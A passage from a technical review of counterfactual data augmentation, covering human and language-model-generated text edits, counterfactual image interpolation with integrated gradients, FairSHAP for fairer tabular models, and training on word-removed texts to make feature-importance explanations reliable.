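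The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, training on word replacements also improved accuracy on every other type of edit. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Joshi and He also trained on 7,000 sentence pairs, a tenth of them edits. Whichever type of edit they used, accuracy over all types together was between 72.9% and 73.4%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary pairs. It seems that a narrow set of edits lowers accuracy most when it makes up a large part of the data, and that a small share can help.

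With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. Edited data did better than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data overtook it. This was presumably because new ordinary examples kept introducing new robust features, while new edits mostly repeated the old kinds.

The effect of the edits also depended on the model. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with the edits (60.2%) as without them (59.7%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without. A stronger model may already be able to learn rare but useful features from ordinary examples, and narrow edits may then teach it to ignore them.

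### How the edits strengthened a spurious link

Joshi and He also found why the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment had trouble with "not". Inserting a negation is an easy way to make a true hypothesis false, and many workers did so. Contradiction was already the most common label among hypotheses with a negative word, and the edits made it even more common. Models trained on edited pairs scored 49.6% on the test with the added phrase, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary pairs. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

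The same thing happened with word overlap. Entailment was already the most common label among pairs whose hypothesis takes nearly all its words from the premise, and it became even more common.

Gardner and colleagues' condition is that edits to each feature should flip the label about half the time. Inserting "not" into a hypothesis can violate this condition because it usually changes the label in a predictable direction, which makes the word itself a clue to the label. The instruction to make small changes probably encourages this edit, since adding "not" is one of the smallest changes possible.

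### Edits written by language models

If narrow edits are the problem, an obvious solution is to have a machine write more varied ones at lower cost. Early attempts failed. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used four programs to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, and added the results to 1,700 original reviews. In their table, this beat training on the same amount of original data in only 8 of 48 comparisons, although they describe it as often better.

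Automatic edits can also introduce errors that human editors rarely make. Suppose the label concerns a product's smell, but a program mistakenly changes the opinion about its taste. If the program cleanly reverses that opinion and then flips the label, the copy teaches the classifier to follow taste and ignore smell. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that earlier theory considered only this worst case. A program may instead write something nonsensical, such as a remark about smell in the middle of the passage on taste. According to the paper's analysis, this is less harmful because it adds noise without strengthening the link between taste and the label.

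Larger language models gave better results. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, borrowed variety from real text. Their system works in three steps:

1. A search program, which they trained on the crowd workers' edits, takes a sentence from a film review and looks through about 8 million review sentences for similar ones with the opposite sentiment.
2. A simple filter reduces the sentences it finds to a list of keywords.
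3. GPT-3 rewrites the original review with the help of those keywords, following the instructions that the crowd workers had received and four worked examples.

They edited the same 1,700 reviews that the crowd workers edited and added the edited versions to the full IMDb training set. SST-2 is another collection of film reviews, with much shorter texts.

| Added to the IMDb training data | IMDb | SST-2 | Tweets | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb |
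|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Crowd workers' edits | 91.3 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 91.1 | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3 edits with the search | 91.2 | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

The edits made up about 7% of the training data, so quantity is unlikely to explain a six-point gain on SST-2. GPT-3 alone matched the crowd workers on all three outside collections, and the search added two points on two of them. Training on the crowd workers' edits still gave the best results on the test set that crowd workers had edited, which again suggests that some of the benefit on that set comes from learning the editors' habits.

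Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, did not require edits to be small. They took GPT-2 models tuned to write only positive or only negative reviews and required the output to keep the main nouns of the original, such as "film", "talents" and "source material", but let everything else change. Classifiers trained with these looser rewrites did better on nearly every test than those trained with two other kinds of automatic edit. On most tests outside film reviews, they also did better than classifiers trained with the crowd workers' edits, despite having fewer training examples. The SST-2 results deserve less trust because the tuning data for the GPT-2 models included the test portion of SST-2. The Amazon, Yelp and Twitter results do not have this problem.

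*CoBA*, from 2025, uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Five trained classifiers then rank the words by importance. Words in the top five of at least three classifiers count as principal, and words in the top five of only one or two count as spurious. The language model rewrites the statements with principal words to reverse the label and keeps those with spurious words. The program also shuffles or drops some of the other statements and swaps gendered words, and the language model turns the result back into prose.

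The voting rule assumes that the five classifiers won't all learn the same shortcut, which is doubtful because they learn from the same data. If they all learned to rely on "horror", they would all vote for it, and the method would treat it as a word that determines the label.

With these copies, BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews rose from 91.5% to 95.4%, and on SNLI from 86.2% to 90.1%. *CoBA* compares this method with other ways of generating extra data, including one in which GPT-4o-mini paraphrases each text without changing its label. Paraphrases brought BERT to 92.2% on IMDb and 90.3% on SNLI, so changing the label seems to have helped on reviews and made no difference on sentence pairs. The crowd workers' edits, which cover only a small part of each collection, raised three newer models to within half a point of *CoBA*'s results on IMDb, and in one case slightly above them.

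Much of the remaining gain may also come from variety. BERT reached 94.9% on IMDb when the statements were turned back into prose "without any modifications". If that description is literal and the labels stayed the same, 3.4 of the 3.9 points did not come from label-changing edits. Shuffling the statements raised accuracy to 95.7%, the highest result. Swapping only gendered words, the fairness edit, lowered it to 92.9%, although a BERT model trained further on *CoBA*'s copies came much closer to the ideal score of 50 on StereoSet (51.4, compared with 58.6 after training on the reviews alone).

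*CoBA* reports its most striking result on the human-edited IMDb reviews, where extra data raised BERT's score from 52.3% to 87.2%. This 35-point gain needs caution because it probably owes a good deal to an unusually weak starting point. BERT had scored 88.3% on revised reviews in 2019, after Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 19,000 ordinary ones, and Dixit and colleagues' classifier scored 83.8% before they added any edits.

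Neither the loose copies nor *CoBA*'s would work well for testing a classifier or explaining its decisions. In one SNLI example, the original describes a woman on the phone by the ocean, who may be talking to her boyfriend. The edited version changes her to a man, and the new hypothesis puts him in a car. If a classifier's output changed between the two versions, nobody could tell whether the gender, the place or the wording was responsible.

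## Two methods that seek fairness and explanation together

Unlike Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifier, a neural network needs a separate method to explain its decisions. Two groups of researchers have used altered inputs both to make a classifier fairer and to explain it. In *Counterfactual Interpolation Augmentation (CIA)*, Qiang, Li and colleagues (2022) generate images that lie between one group and another, and use them both to train the classifier and to compute attribution maps. In *FairSHAP*, Zhu, Bian and You (2025) work with tables of data. They compute importance scores first, then use them to choose which values in the training data to alter.

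### Generating images between two groups

Changing the gender in a photograph means redrawing much of the face. Qiang and colleagues do this with a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Both networks also receive the label $y$ (for example, whether the person is blond) and the sensitive attribute $s$ (gender). Because the decoder already has the gender, $z$ only needs to describe the rest of the picture. Training minimises

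$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y,s)}\left[\log p(x \mid z,y,s)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x,y,s)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

where $q$ is the encoder and $p(x \mid z,y,s)$ the decoder. The expectation penalises rebuilt images that differ from the originals. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output strays from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, which discourages it from storing information in $z$ that the decoder doesn't need.

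The trained autoencoder then makes the copies:

1. The encoder turns a training image into $z$.
2. A program picks a point on the line from the image's own attribute $s$ to the other value $s'$, namely $\tilde{s} = (1-\delta)s + \delta s'$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
3. The decoder draws an image from $z$, $y$ and $\tilde{s}$.
4. The new image keeps the label $y$ and joins the training data.

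At $\delta = 0$ the result is roughly the original image, and at $\delta = 1$ it is the full counterfactual. Qiang and colleagues made 10, 20 or 30 copies of each image at different values of $\delta$. If the steps are even and reach $s'$, every image ends up with the same series of attribute values, whichever value it started with, so the attribute no longer helps predict the label. A single copy at $\delta = 1$ would balance the data just as well, but Qiang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether the intermediate images are needed for training.

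The autoencoder also learns from the biased data it is supposed to correct. If the data contain few blond men, the decoder has few examples from which to learn how to generate them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) argues that generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, are better suited to complex images, especially when a fairness test needs realistic ones.

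### Results on coloured digits

In the simpler experiment, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour was a strong but spurious clue to the label in the training data. They compared their method with LAFTR and PriorTraining, which both train a network against an adversary that learns to recover the colour from the network's internal features.

| Training | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on test images (%) |
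|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.48 | 18.08 |
| LAFTR | 74.14 | 75.22 |
| PriorTraining | 74.62 | 75.46 |
| 10 copies per image | 79.64 | 78.16 |
| 20 copies per image | 79.95 | 78.23 |
| 30 copies per image | 79.97 | 78.69 |

A classifier that ignored the colour and guessed would probably have gained 32 of the 61 points between 18.08% and 78.69%. The task is presumably to sort the digits into two classes, since two colours could not identify ten separate digits with 79% accuracy. Guessing would then score 50%, and a score of 18% means that most test images had the colour that went with the other label in training.

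The retrained classifier does almost equally well on training and test images, although the colours mean different things in the two sets. This is better evidence that it ignores colour, but LAFTR and PriorTraining also do almost equally well on both sets. The new method's lead of about three points over them on the test images therefore seems to come from recognising digits better rather than from relying less on colour.

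### Results on faces

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of faces, each with 40 yes/no attributes, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022). Qiang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect blond hair and heavy makeup, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used two kinds of test set from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). A balanced set has equal numbers of each combination of label and gender. A bias-conflict set keeps only the half of it that goes against the pattern in the training data, such as men with blond hair and women without makeup.

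They also took the results for two rival methods from that paper. Group DRO trains a classifier to do as well as possible on whichever combination of label and gender it handles worst. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one network to rely on shortcuts, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first network gets wrong. Unlike Group DRO and the autoencoder, LfF needs no gender labels.

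The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies that Qiang and colleagues report. Half the examples in each balanced set fit the pattern and the other half conflict with it, so the accuracy on the fitting half equals twice the balanced accuracy minus the bias-conflict accuracy.

| Target | Training | Balanced set (%) | Bias-conflict set (%) | Fitting half (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
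| Hair colour | Ordinary | 69.14 | 50.26 | 88.02 | 37.76 |
| | Group DRO | 85.43 | 83.40 | 87.46 | 4.06 |
| | LfF | 84.24 | 81.24 | 87.24 | 6.00 |
| | 30 copies per image | 85.60 | 84.17 | 87.03 | 2.86 |
| Heavy makeup | Ordinary | 61.45 | 31.56 | 91.34 | 59.78 |
| | Group DRO | 64.88 | 50.24 | 79.52 | 29.28 |
| | LfF | 66.20 | 45.48 | 86.92 | 41.44 |
| | 30 copies per image | 68.39 | 50.16 | 86.62 | 36.46 |

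The gap is the average of two differences between women and men, in true positive rates and in false positive rates. The fairness criterion of equalized odds requires both differences to be zero. Training on the copies nearly closed the gap for hair colour but left a gap of 36 points for makeup. For makeup, Group DRO was fairer by this measure, although it was less accurate overall.

The lead over Group DRO on hair colour is only 0.77 points on the bias-conflict set, which is weak evidence of a real advantage. Nam and colleagues report a spread of 0.67 points for Group DRO over three runs, and they used a different network. The improvement over ordinary training is far too large for variation between runs or a different network to explain, even though the method added copies of only 10,000 of the more than 160,000 training photographs.

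The makeup results are harder to interpret. An accuracy of 50% on a yes/no question is no better than guessing. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) excluded this benchmark as unreliable because "heavy makeup" is a subjective label and the test set contains few people from the rarest group.

Qiang and colleagues start from Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness and add the condition that an image and its counterfactual share the same true label. Their experiments report accuracy on real images but not how often a prediction changes between an image and its counterfactual, which would be closer to the definition.

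### Integrated gradients

For the explanations, Qiang and colleagues adapt integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient measures how quickly a network's output changes when one input value changes slightly. It can be zero even for an important feature. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output.

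Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moving to the real input in small steps, and adding up the gradients along the way. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The feature scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole change in output.

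Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property they call completeness. If the output for the baseline is close to zero, the scores divide the output itself among the pixels. The route need not be a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, the scores

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

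also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same values and the same role in the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the path in advance, so they do not free the method from assumptions.

### The path from the counterfactual to the image

Qiang and colleagues replace the black image with the person's or digit's counterfactual, and the straight line with the generated images between that counterfactual and the original. They argue that the black baseline is arbitrary and can produce maps that confuse shape with colour, while their path focuses on the intended features and "does not get distracted by the sensitive attribute".

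A path integral from $x'$ to $x$, however, accounts for $F(x) - F(x')$. Here the two images differ in the sensitive attribute, so the scores divide up the effect of changing that attribute. In a fair classifier this effect should be close to zero, so the positive and negative scores should cancel. A pixel that stays the same along the path scores exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Such a map could help find where a classifier reacts to gender or colour, but it cannot show why the classifier recognised a digit.

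The formula that Qiang and colleagues print also contains an additional factor:

$$\mathrm{CGI}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\delta))}{\partial \gamma_i(\delta)}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_i(\delta)}{\partial \delta}\,d\delta.$$

In ordinary integrated gradients, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes along a straight line. In the formula for counterfactual gradients integration (CGI), the derivative of $\gamma_i$ is already the pixel's rate of change, so also multiplying by $(x_i - x'_i)$ counts the change twice.

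An invented example with one pixel from a digit's stroke shows the effect. The pixel's (red, green) values are $(1, 0)$ in the red original and $(0, 1)$ in the green counterfactual. A perfectly fair classifier responds only to total brightness, with $F = 0.9 \times (\text{red} + \text{green})$, so its output is 0.9 for both versions. These are the scores along a straight path from green to red.

| Formula | Score for red | Score for green | Sum |
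|---|---|---|---|
| Standard path integral | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| With the additional factor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The standard scores cancel, which correctly reports that the colour made no difference. With the additional factor they add up to 1.8, which is neither the change in output nor the output itself. On a straight path the factor squares the change in each pixel, so a decrease counts the same as an increase. (Read literally, the printed formula also runs from the original to the counterfactual, which would reverse every sign.)

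This may explain the clear digit shapes and low noise that Qiang and colleagues present as evidence of their maps' quality. If only the digit changes colour, the background must score zero and the digit will stand out, whatever the classifier relies on. On faces, their map for heavy makeup highlights the eyes and lips. The classifier may rely on makeup there, or these may be areas that the autoencoder redraws when it changes a person's gender.

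The factor might be a misprint that is absent from their software. If so, completeness would hold, but the scores would still explain only the effect of the sensitive attribute.

Qiang and colleagues also report that the classifier's output keeps changing over more of their path than over the straight line from a black image. They count this as an advantage because integrated gradients can be noisy where the output hardly changes. But colour changes along their path, and a classifier that ignores colour should give nearly the same output throughout. If they ran this test on the retrained classifier, the result suggests that it still reacts to colour.

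Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) give a further reason for caution in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. If a path only removes information from an image, a change in output shows that the removed information mattered, but if the path also adds information, the output may change because of a feature that was never in the image. Their method, BlurIG, therefore runs from a completely blurred copy of the image to the sharp original and needs no separate baseline. A path from a woman's face to a man's both removes and adds features, so a change in output along it may not be due to anything in the original image.

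### Insertion and deletion scores

Qiang and colleagues compared the three explanation methods with two scores from *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's probability for its original answer. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. For the insertion score, the program starts from an image without information and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

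| Measure | Counterfactual path | BlurIG | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, deletion (lower is better) | 0.1649 | 0.2693 | 0.2080 |
| Digits, insertion (higher is better) | 0.6253 | 0.5014 | 0.5591 |
| Faces, deletion (lower is better) | 0.0746 | 0.0638 | 0.1038 |
| Faces, insertion (higher is better) | 0.3264 | 0.3016 | 0.2514 |

The counterfactual path did best on three of the four measures. The paper's text says this method had higher insertion and lower deletion scores than the others, but BlurIG had a better deletion score on faces. The comparison on faces used only 128 images.

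*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply focused maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It argues for deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, while insertion starts from a black image unlike real inputs. On that view, BlurIG's win on faces is the more informative of the two results. Both scores depend on how a classifier responds to images with missing pixels, which may be a poor guide to how it handles whole ones.

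These results do not separate the effect of the new training from that of the new explanation method. Qiang and colleagues compared training methods on accuracy, and explanation methods on deletion and insertion. To test whether training on the generated images makes a classifier easier to explain, they would have needed to apply each explanation method to both the ordinary and the retrained classifier, but they did not report such a comparison.

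The coloured digits would have suited it well. The ordinary classifier relies heavily on colour, as its 18% accuracy on the test images shows. A faithful explanation should reveal this, and should stop pointing to colour once the classifier has been retrained. Qiang and colleagues instead aim for explanations that stay free of bias when applied to a fair classifier. They acknowledge that, without knowing the true contributions, nobody can be sure whether a map reflects the intended feature or the sensitive one. An explanation method that displayed the digit's shape both before and after retraining would hide the ordinary classifier's reliance on colour from an auditor.

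*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) gives generated images a clearer role in explanations than earlier work did. Its method searches a generative model's compressed representation of an image for a change that alters the classifier's prediction, then measures how much named features of the image changed and uses these amounts as importance scores. The altered image gets a different prediction, so there is a real difference in output to explain. Goldwasser and Hooker demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and CelebA.

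### How FairSHAP chooses which values to alter

In a table of data, each column already has a name, and altering one value is easy. The difficulty is choosing which value to alter. Zhu, Bian and You base this choice on what they call discriminative risk, which is how much a model's output changes when only the sensitive attribute $A$ is flipped in a row whose other columns are $\check{x}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DR}} = |f(\check{x}, A = 0) - f(\check{x}, A = 1)|.$$

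They divide this risk among the columns with Shapley values. For $n$ columns, averaging over all orders gives column $k$ the value

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left(v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\right).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all columns. Usually $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the columns in $S$. In FairSHAP it is the discriminative risk of a mixed row, which takes the columns in $S$ from the person and the rest from a similar person in the other group. The scores therefore measure how much each column adds to the model's sensitivity to an attribute such as sex, rather than to its prediction.

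The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Match each person to the most similar person in the other group.
3. Compute the Shapley value of every column in every row.
4. Wherever a value scores 0.05 or more, replace it with the match's value, and leave the label unchanged.
5. Train a new model on the altered table.

The altered rows replace the originals, so the table stays the same size, though Zhu and colleagues call this data augmentation. Each group takes values from the other.

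In an invented example, a woman works 20 hours a week, rents her home and has repaid a loan. Her closest match is a man who works 40 hours and owns his home. The model's discriminative risk for each mixture of their records is as follows.

| Columns taken from the woman | Hours | Home | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | Owns | 0.02 |
| Hours | 20 | Owns | 0.12 |
| Home | 40 | Rents | 0.09 |
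| Both (her real record) | 20 | Rents | 0.13 |

Adding her hours raises the risk by 0.10 if they come first and by 0.04 if they come after her housing, so hours score the average, 0.07. Housing adds 0.07 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes after hours, so it scores 0.04. Only hours reach the threshold. FairSHAP changes her 20 hours to 40 and leaves the rest of her row, including the label "repaid", unchanged. The sex column always scores zero because the risk already compares both of its values.

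Her risk falls from 0.13 to 0.09. That is a reduction of 0.04, less than the 0.07 that the score for hours would suggest, because renting produces part of the same effect. Zhu and colleagues account for such overlaps with a residual term $\mathcal{I}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DR}}(\text{after}) = L_{\mathrm{DR}}(\text{before}) - \sum_{k \text{ altered}} \phi_k + \mathcal{I}.$$

In this example $\mathcal{I} = 0.03$. An early version of the paper left out this term and guaranteed a reduction of at least 0.05 for every altered value. The later version argues that $\mathcal{I}$ is small when the match is close, but the proof requires a model whose output varies smoothly. The main experiments use XGBoost, which combines decision trees, and a tree's output changes in jumps. The formula also describes only the old model's output on an altered row, so it does not guarantee that a new model trained on the altered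 table will treat real people more equally.

### Results on seven comparisons

Zhu and colleagues tested FairSHAP on five public datasets, two of them with both sex and race. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and Adult contains census records. All figures are percentages or percentage points, measured before and after the alterations and averaged over five splits of the data.

| Data and attribute | Accuracy | Discriminative risk | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates | Values altered |
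|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 66.50 → 66.30 | 7.85 → 2.43 | 5.12 → 3.01 | 12.87 → 11.26 | 1.56 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.98 → 66.09 | 8.83 → 6.29 | 15.48 → 13.26 | 12.43 → 9.85 | 1.13 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.89 → 66.27 | 9.95 → 8.42 | 14.36 → 13.44 | 14.38 → 15.68 | 1.26 |
| Adult, sex | 87.22 → 86.92 | 3.15 → 2.73 | 18.05 → 15.58 | 7.35 → 3.93 | 0.12 |
| Adult, race | 87.21 → 87.20 | 3.98 → 2.84 | 10.34 → 8.51 | 8.08 → 2.87 | 0.14 |
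| Census income, sex | 93.77 → 93.81 | 7.67 → 7.32 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Credit default, sex | 81.41 → 81.45 | 2.26 → 2.14 | 3.35 → 3.06 | 3.48 → 2.16 | 0.04 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and almost every fairness measure in the table improved. The best results are on Adult, where altering about one value in 800 roughly halved the gap in true positive rates for sex and cut it by nearly two thirds for race. The result is much weaker on German credit, where the same measure improved by 1.6 points but varied by almost 8 points between splits. Accuracy on COMPAS fell slightly for both attributes in the results, contrary to the claim in the text that it rose.

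Another group measure, the difference in precision between groups, got worse in three of the seven comparisons. The largest increase was on German credit, from 13.4 to 18.5 points.

Discriminative risk is a weak measure of success because a model can score zero by ignoring the sensitive column, as in the car insurance example. Zhu and colleagues hope that treating individuals fairly will also make the model fair to groups. They prove that the gap in average scores between groups is at most the discriminative risk plus a measure of how much the groups' other features differ. The second term can be large. When they deleted race from COMPAS, the risk was zero by definition, but the gap in positive predictions grew from 14.4 to 20.7 points.

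The group measures are a more demanding test, and FairSHAP usually did better on them than deleting the column. It left a smaller gap in true positive rates in six of the seven comparisons and a smaller gap in positive predictions in four, with one tie. But for sex on COMPAS, deleting the column did better on both measures. A third method, which removes correlations with the sensitive attribute from all the other columns, brought the risk close to zero in most comparisons, but it altered about 90% or more of the values.

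### If the importance scores are wrong

Shapley values can be inaccurate. Computing them exactly takes too long for tables with many columns, so FairSHAP estimates them from samples. The mixed rows may also fall outside the classifier's training distribution. If inaccurate scores lead FairSHAP to change the wrong columns, it will corrupt some useful values and leave the source of the bias in place.

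In an experiment that gives an idea of the drawback, Zhu and colleagues matched people as before but chose the replacements at random instead of by score, altering about the same number of values. The sensitive attribute is sex throughout.

| Data | Risk, original | Risk, random choice | Risk, FairSHAP | True positive gap, original | True positive gap, random choice | True positive gap, FairSHAP |
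|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 7.85 | 6.40 | 2.43 | 12.87 | 16.19 | 11.26 |
| COMPAS | 8.83 | 7.21 | 6.29 | 12.43 | 11.25 | 9.85 |
| Adult | 3.15 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 7.35 | 7.61 | 3.93 |
| Census income | 7.67 | 7.44 | 7.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Credit default | 2.26 | 2.17 | 2.14 | 3.48 | 2.59 | 2.16 |

On every dataset except German credit, random choices achieved between 64% and 88% of FairSHAP's reduction in discriminative risk. Most of that reduction came from exchanging values between similar people, so wrong scores would have made little difference. The scores mattered more for group fairness. On Adult, random choices slightly widened the gap in true positive rates, while FairSHAP nearly halved it.

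How the scores are estimated also matters. On German credit, three standard estimators all cut the risk to between 2.4 and 2.7 points. Two also reduced the gap in true positive rates, from 12.9 points to 11.3 and 11.8, but the third widened it to 16.9.

Wrong scores would do more harm to the explanation. Zhu and colleagues present FairSHAP as a transparent method that shows where the bias comes from, but they did not test the scores on data with a known source of bias. The fairness results don't show that the scores are correct, because random choices also reduced the risk, so a model can improve even when the scores point to the wrong column. The scores also describe the original model, which FairSHAP then replaces, so explaining the new model's decisions requires computing new scores.

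## Training on inputs with words removed to make explanations reliable

Importance scores for text often depend on how a classifier responds to texts with most of their words missing, which are unlike anything in its training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed adding such texts to the training data. They call this counterfactual training, and it is a form of counterfactual data augmentation that removes words at random.

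### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many explanations of a text come down to a short list of highlighted words. Hase and colleagues judge such lists with two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark made of datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its own original answer on the full text $x$. Let $x_E$ be the text with only the highlighted words $E$ left in, and $x_{\setminus E}$ the text with only those words taken out. Then

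$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_E), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus E}).$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the model stays nearly as confident when given only the highlighted words, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model loses confidence when those words are removed.

Suppose a classifier gives "The film looks lovely but the story is painfully dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Two possible explanations score as follows (all probabilities are invented).

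| Highlighted words | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "painfully", "dull" | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "film", "story" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

"Painfully dull" does better on both measures. Sufficiency can also be negative. If "painfully dull" alone had scored 0.95, because "lovely" was no longer there to lower the score, its sufficiency would have been −0.05.

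The example highlights a fifth of the words. Hase and colleagues average each measure over explanations that highlight 5, 10, 20 and 50% of a text, and report the results in percentage points. A good score does not mean the highlighted words look sensible to a reader. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that words people had marked as important do not always score well on these measures.

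### The untrained response to a missing word

Both measures depend on the model's output for a text with words removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that when performance falls after a removal, it is unclear whether the cause is the loss of useful information or the unusual input. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the features caused the output to change.

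Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people take an explanation to mean. A person who hears that "dull" was important expects this to reflect what the model learned about "dull" from its training data. But a model has learned little about inputs with words removed, so its output on them depends heavily on its starting point, the settings its designer chose, and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

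Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a program replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. Because each input is one word long, this always leaves a lone mask. The dictionary contains no masks, so the model never learned how to classify one, yet every explanation depends on its prediction for that input.

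In a hypothetical example, two training runs with different seeds produce models that agree on every real word. Both models give "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative and "gripping" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

| Training run | Probability that a mask is negative | Importance of "dull" | Importance of "gripping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second seed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

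In the second run, "gripping" appears to matter seventeen times as much as "dull". The two models learned the same thing about both words, and the difference comes entirely from a response that neither model learned.

### Adding fragments to the training data

The remedy is to give the model a learned response to missing words:

1. For each text in a training batch, a program picks one of four shares at random: 5, 10, 20 or 50%.
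2. It keeps that share of the tokens, again at random, and removes the rest.
3. The copy gets the original's label and joins the original in the batch, which doubles the batch's size.
4. Training lowers the loss on originals and copies together.

If the task is to answer a question about a document, no words are removed from the question. Removing the words that an actual explanation picks out would make training far too slow with some explanation methods, because they need thousands of model outputs to explain a single prediction.

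In the single-word example, training on masked copies would push the output for a mask towards the share of negative words in the dictionary. If half the words are negative, the output for a mask should be near 0.50 with both seeds, and "dull" and "gripping" should each score about 0.45 in both runs.

A copy with words removed can keep the full review's label, even though that label may no longer fit the remaining words, because the usual classification loss is lowest when the output probabilities match the actual label frequencies. For example, if the program cuts a sentence from a negative review down to "The film looks lovely", the copy is still labelled "negative". Suppose that 100 copies consist of just those words, 80 of them from positive reviews and 20 from negative ones. The best output is then a 20% probability of "negative", which is a reasonable estimate of what the full review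 said.

The labels are therefore less harmful than they seem, but they affect what the scores mean. The model learns to predict the label of a longer text from the words that remain, which is a different task from judging the sentiment of a short text. The two tasks could conflict if users also give the model short, complete comments.

Hase and colleagues found that the extra training slightly reduced accuracy on full texts. Over six datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Results ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER, where a model checks claims against documents, to a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, which uses reports of clinical trials. The researchers leave the cause of the difference in accuracy to later work.

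The procedure also produces a different model. A developer who plans ahead can deploy the new model, so the explanations describe the model that makes the decisions. The procedure does not help an auditor learn why a bank's existing classifier rejected someone last year, because the retrained model could rely on different features.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of taking a token out of a text:

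- Cut it out, so that the text becomes shorter.
- Replace it with a mask token.
- Set its embedding to zeros.
- Leave it in place but block the rest of the network from attending to it.
- Let a language model fill the gap with plausible words, and combine the classifier's outputs over several fillings.

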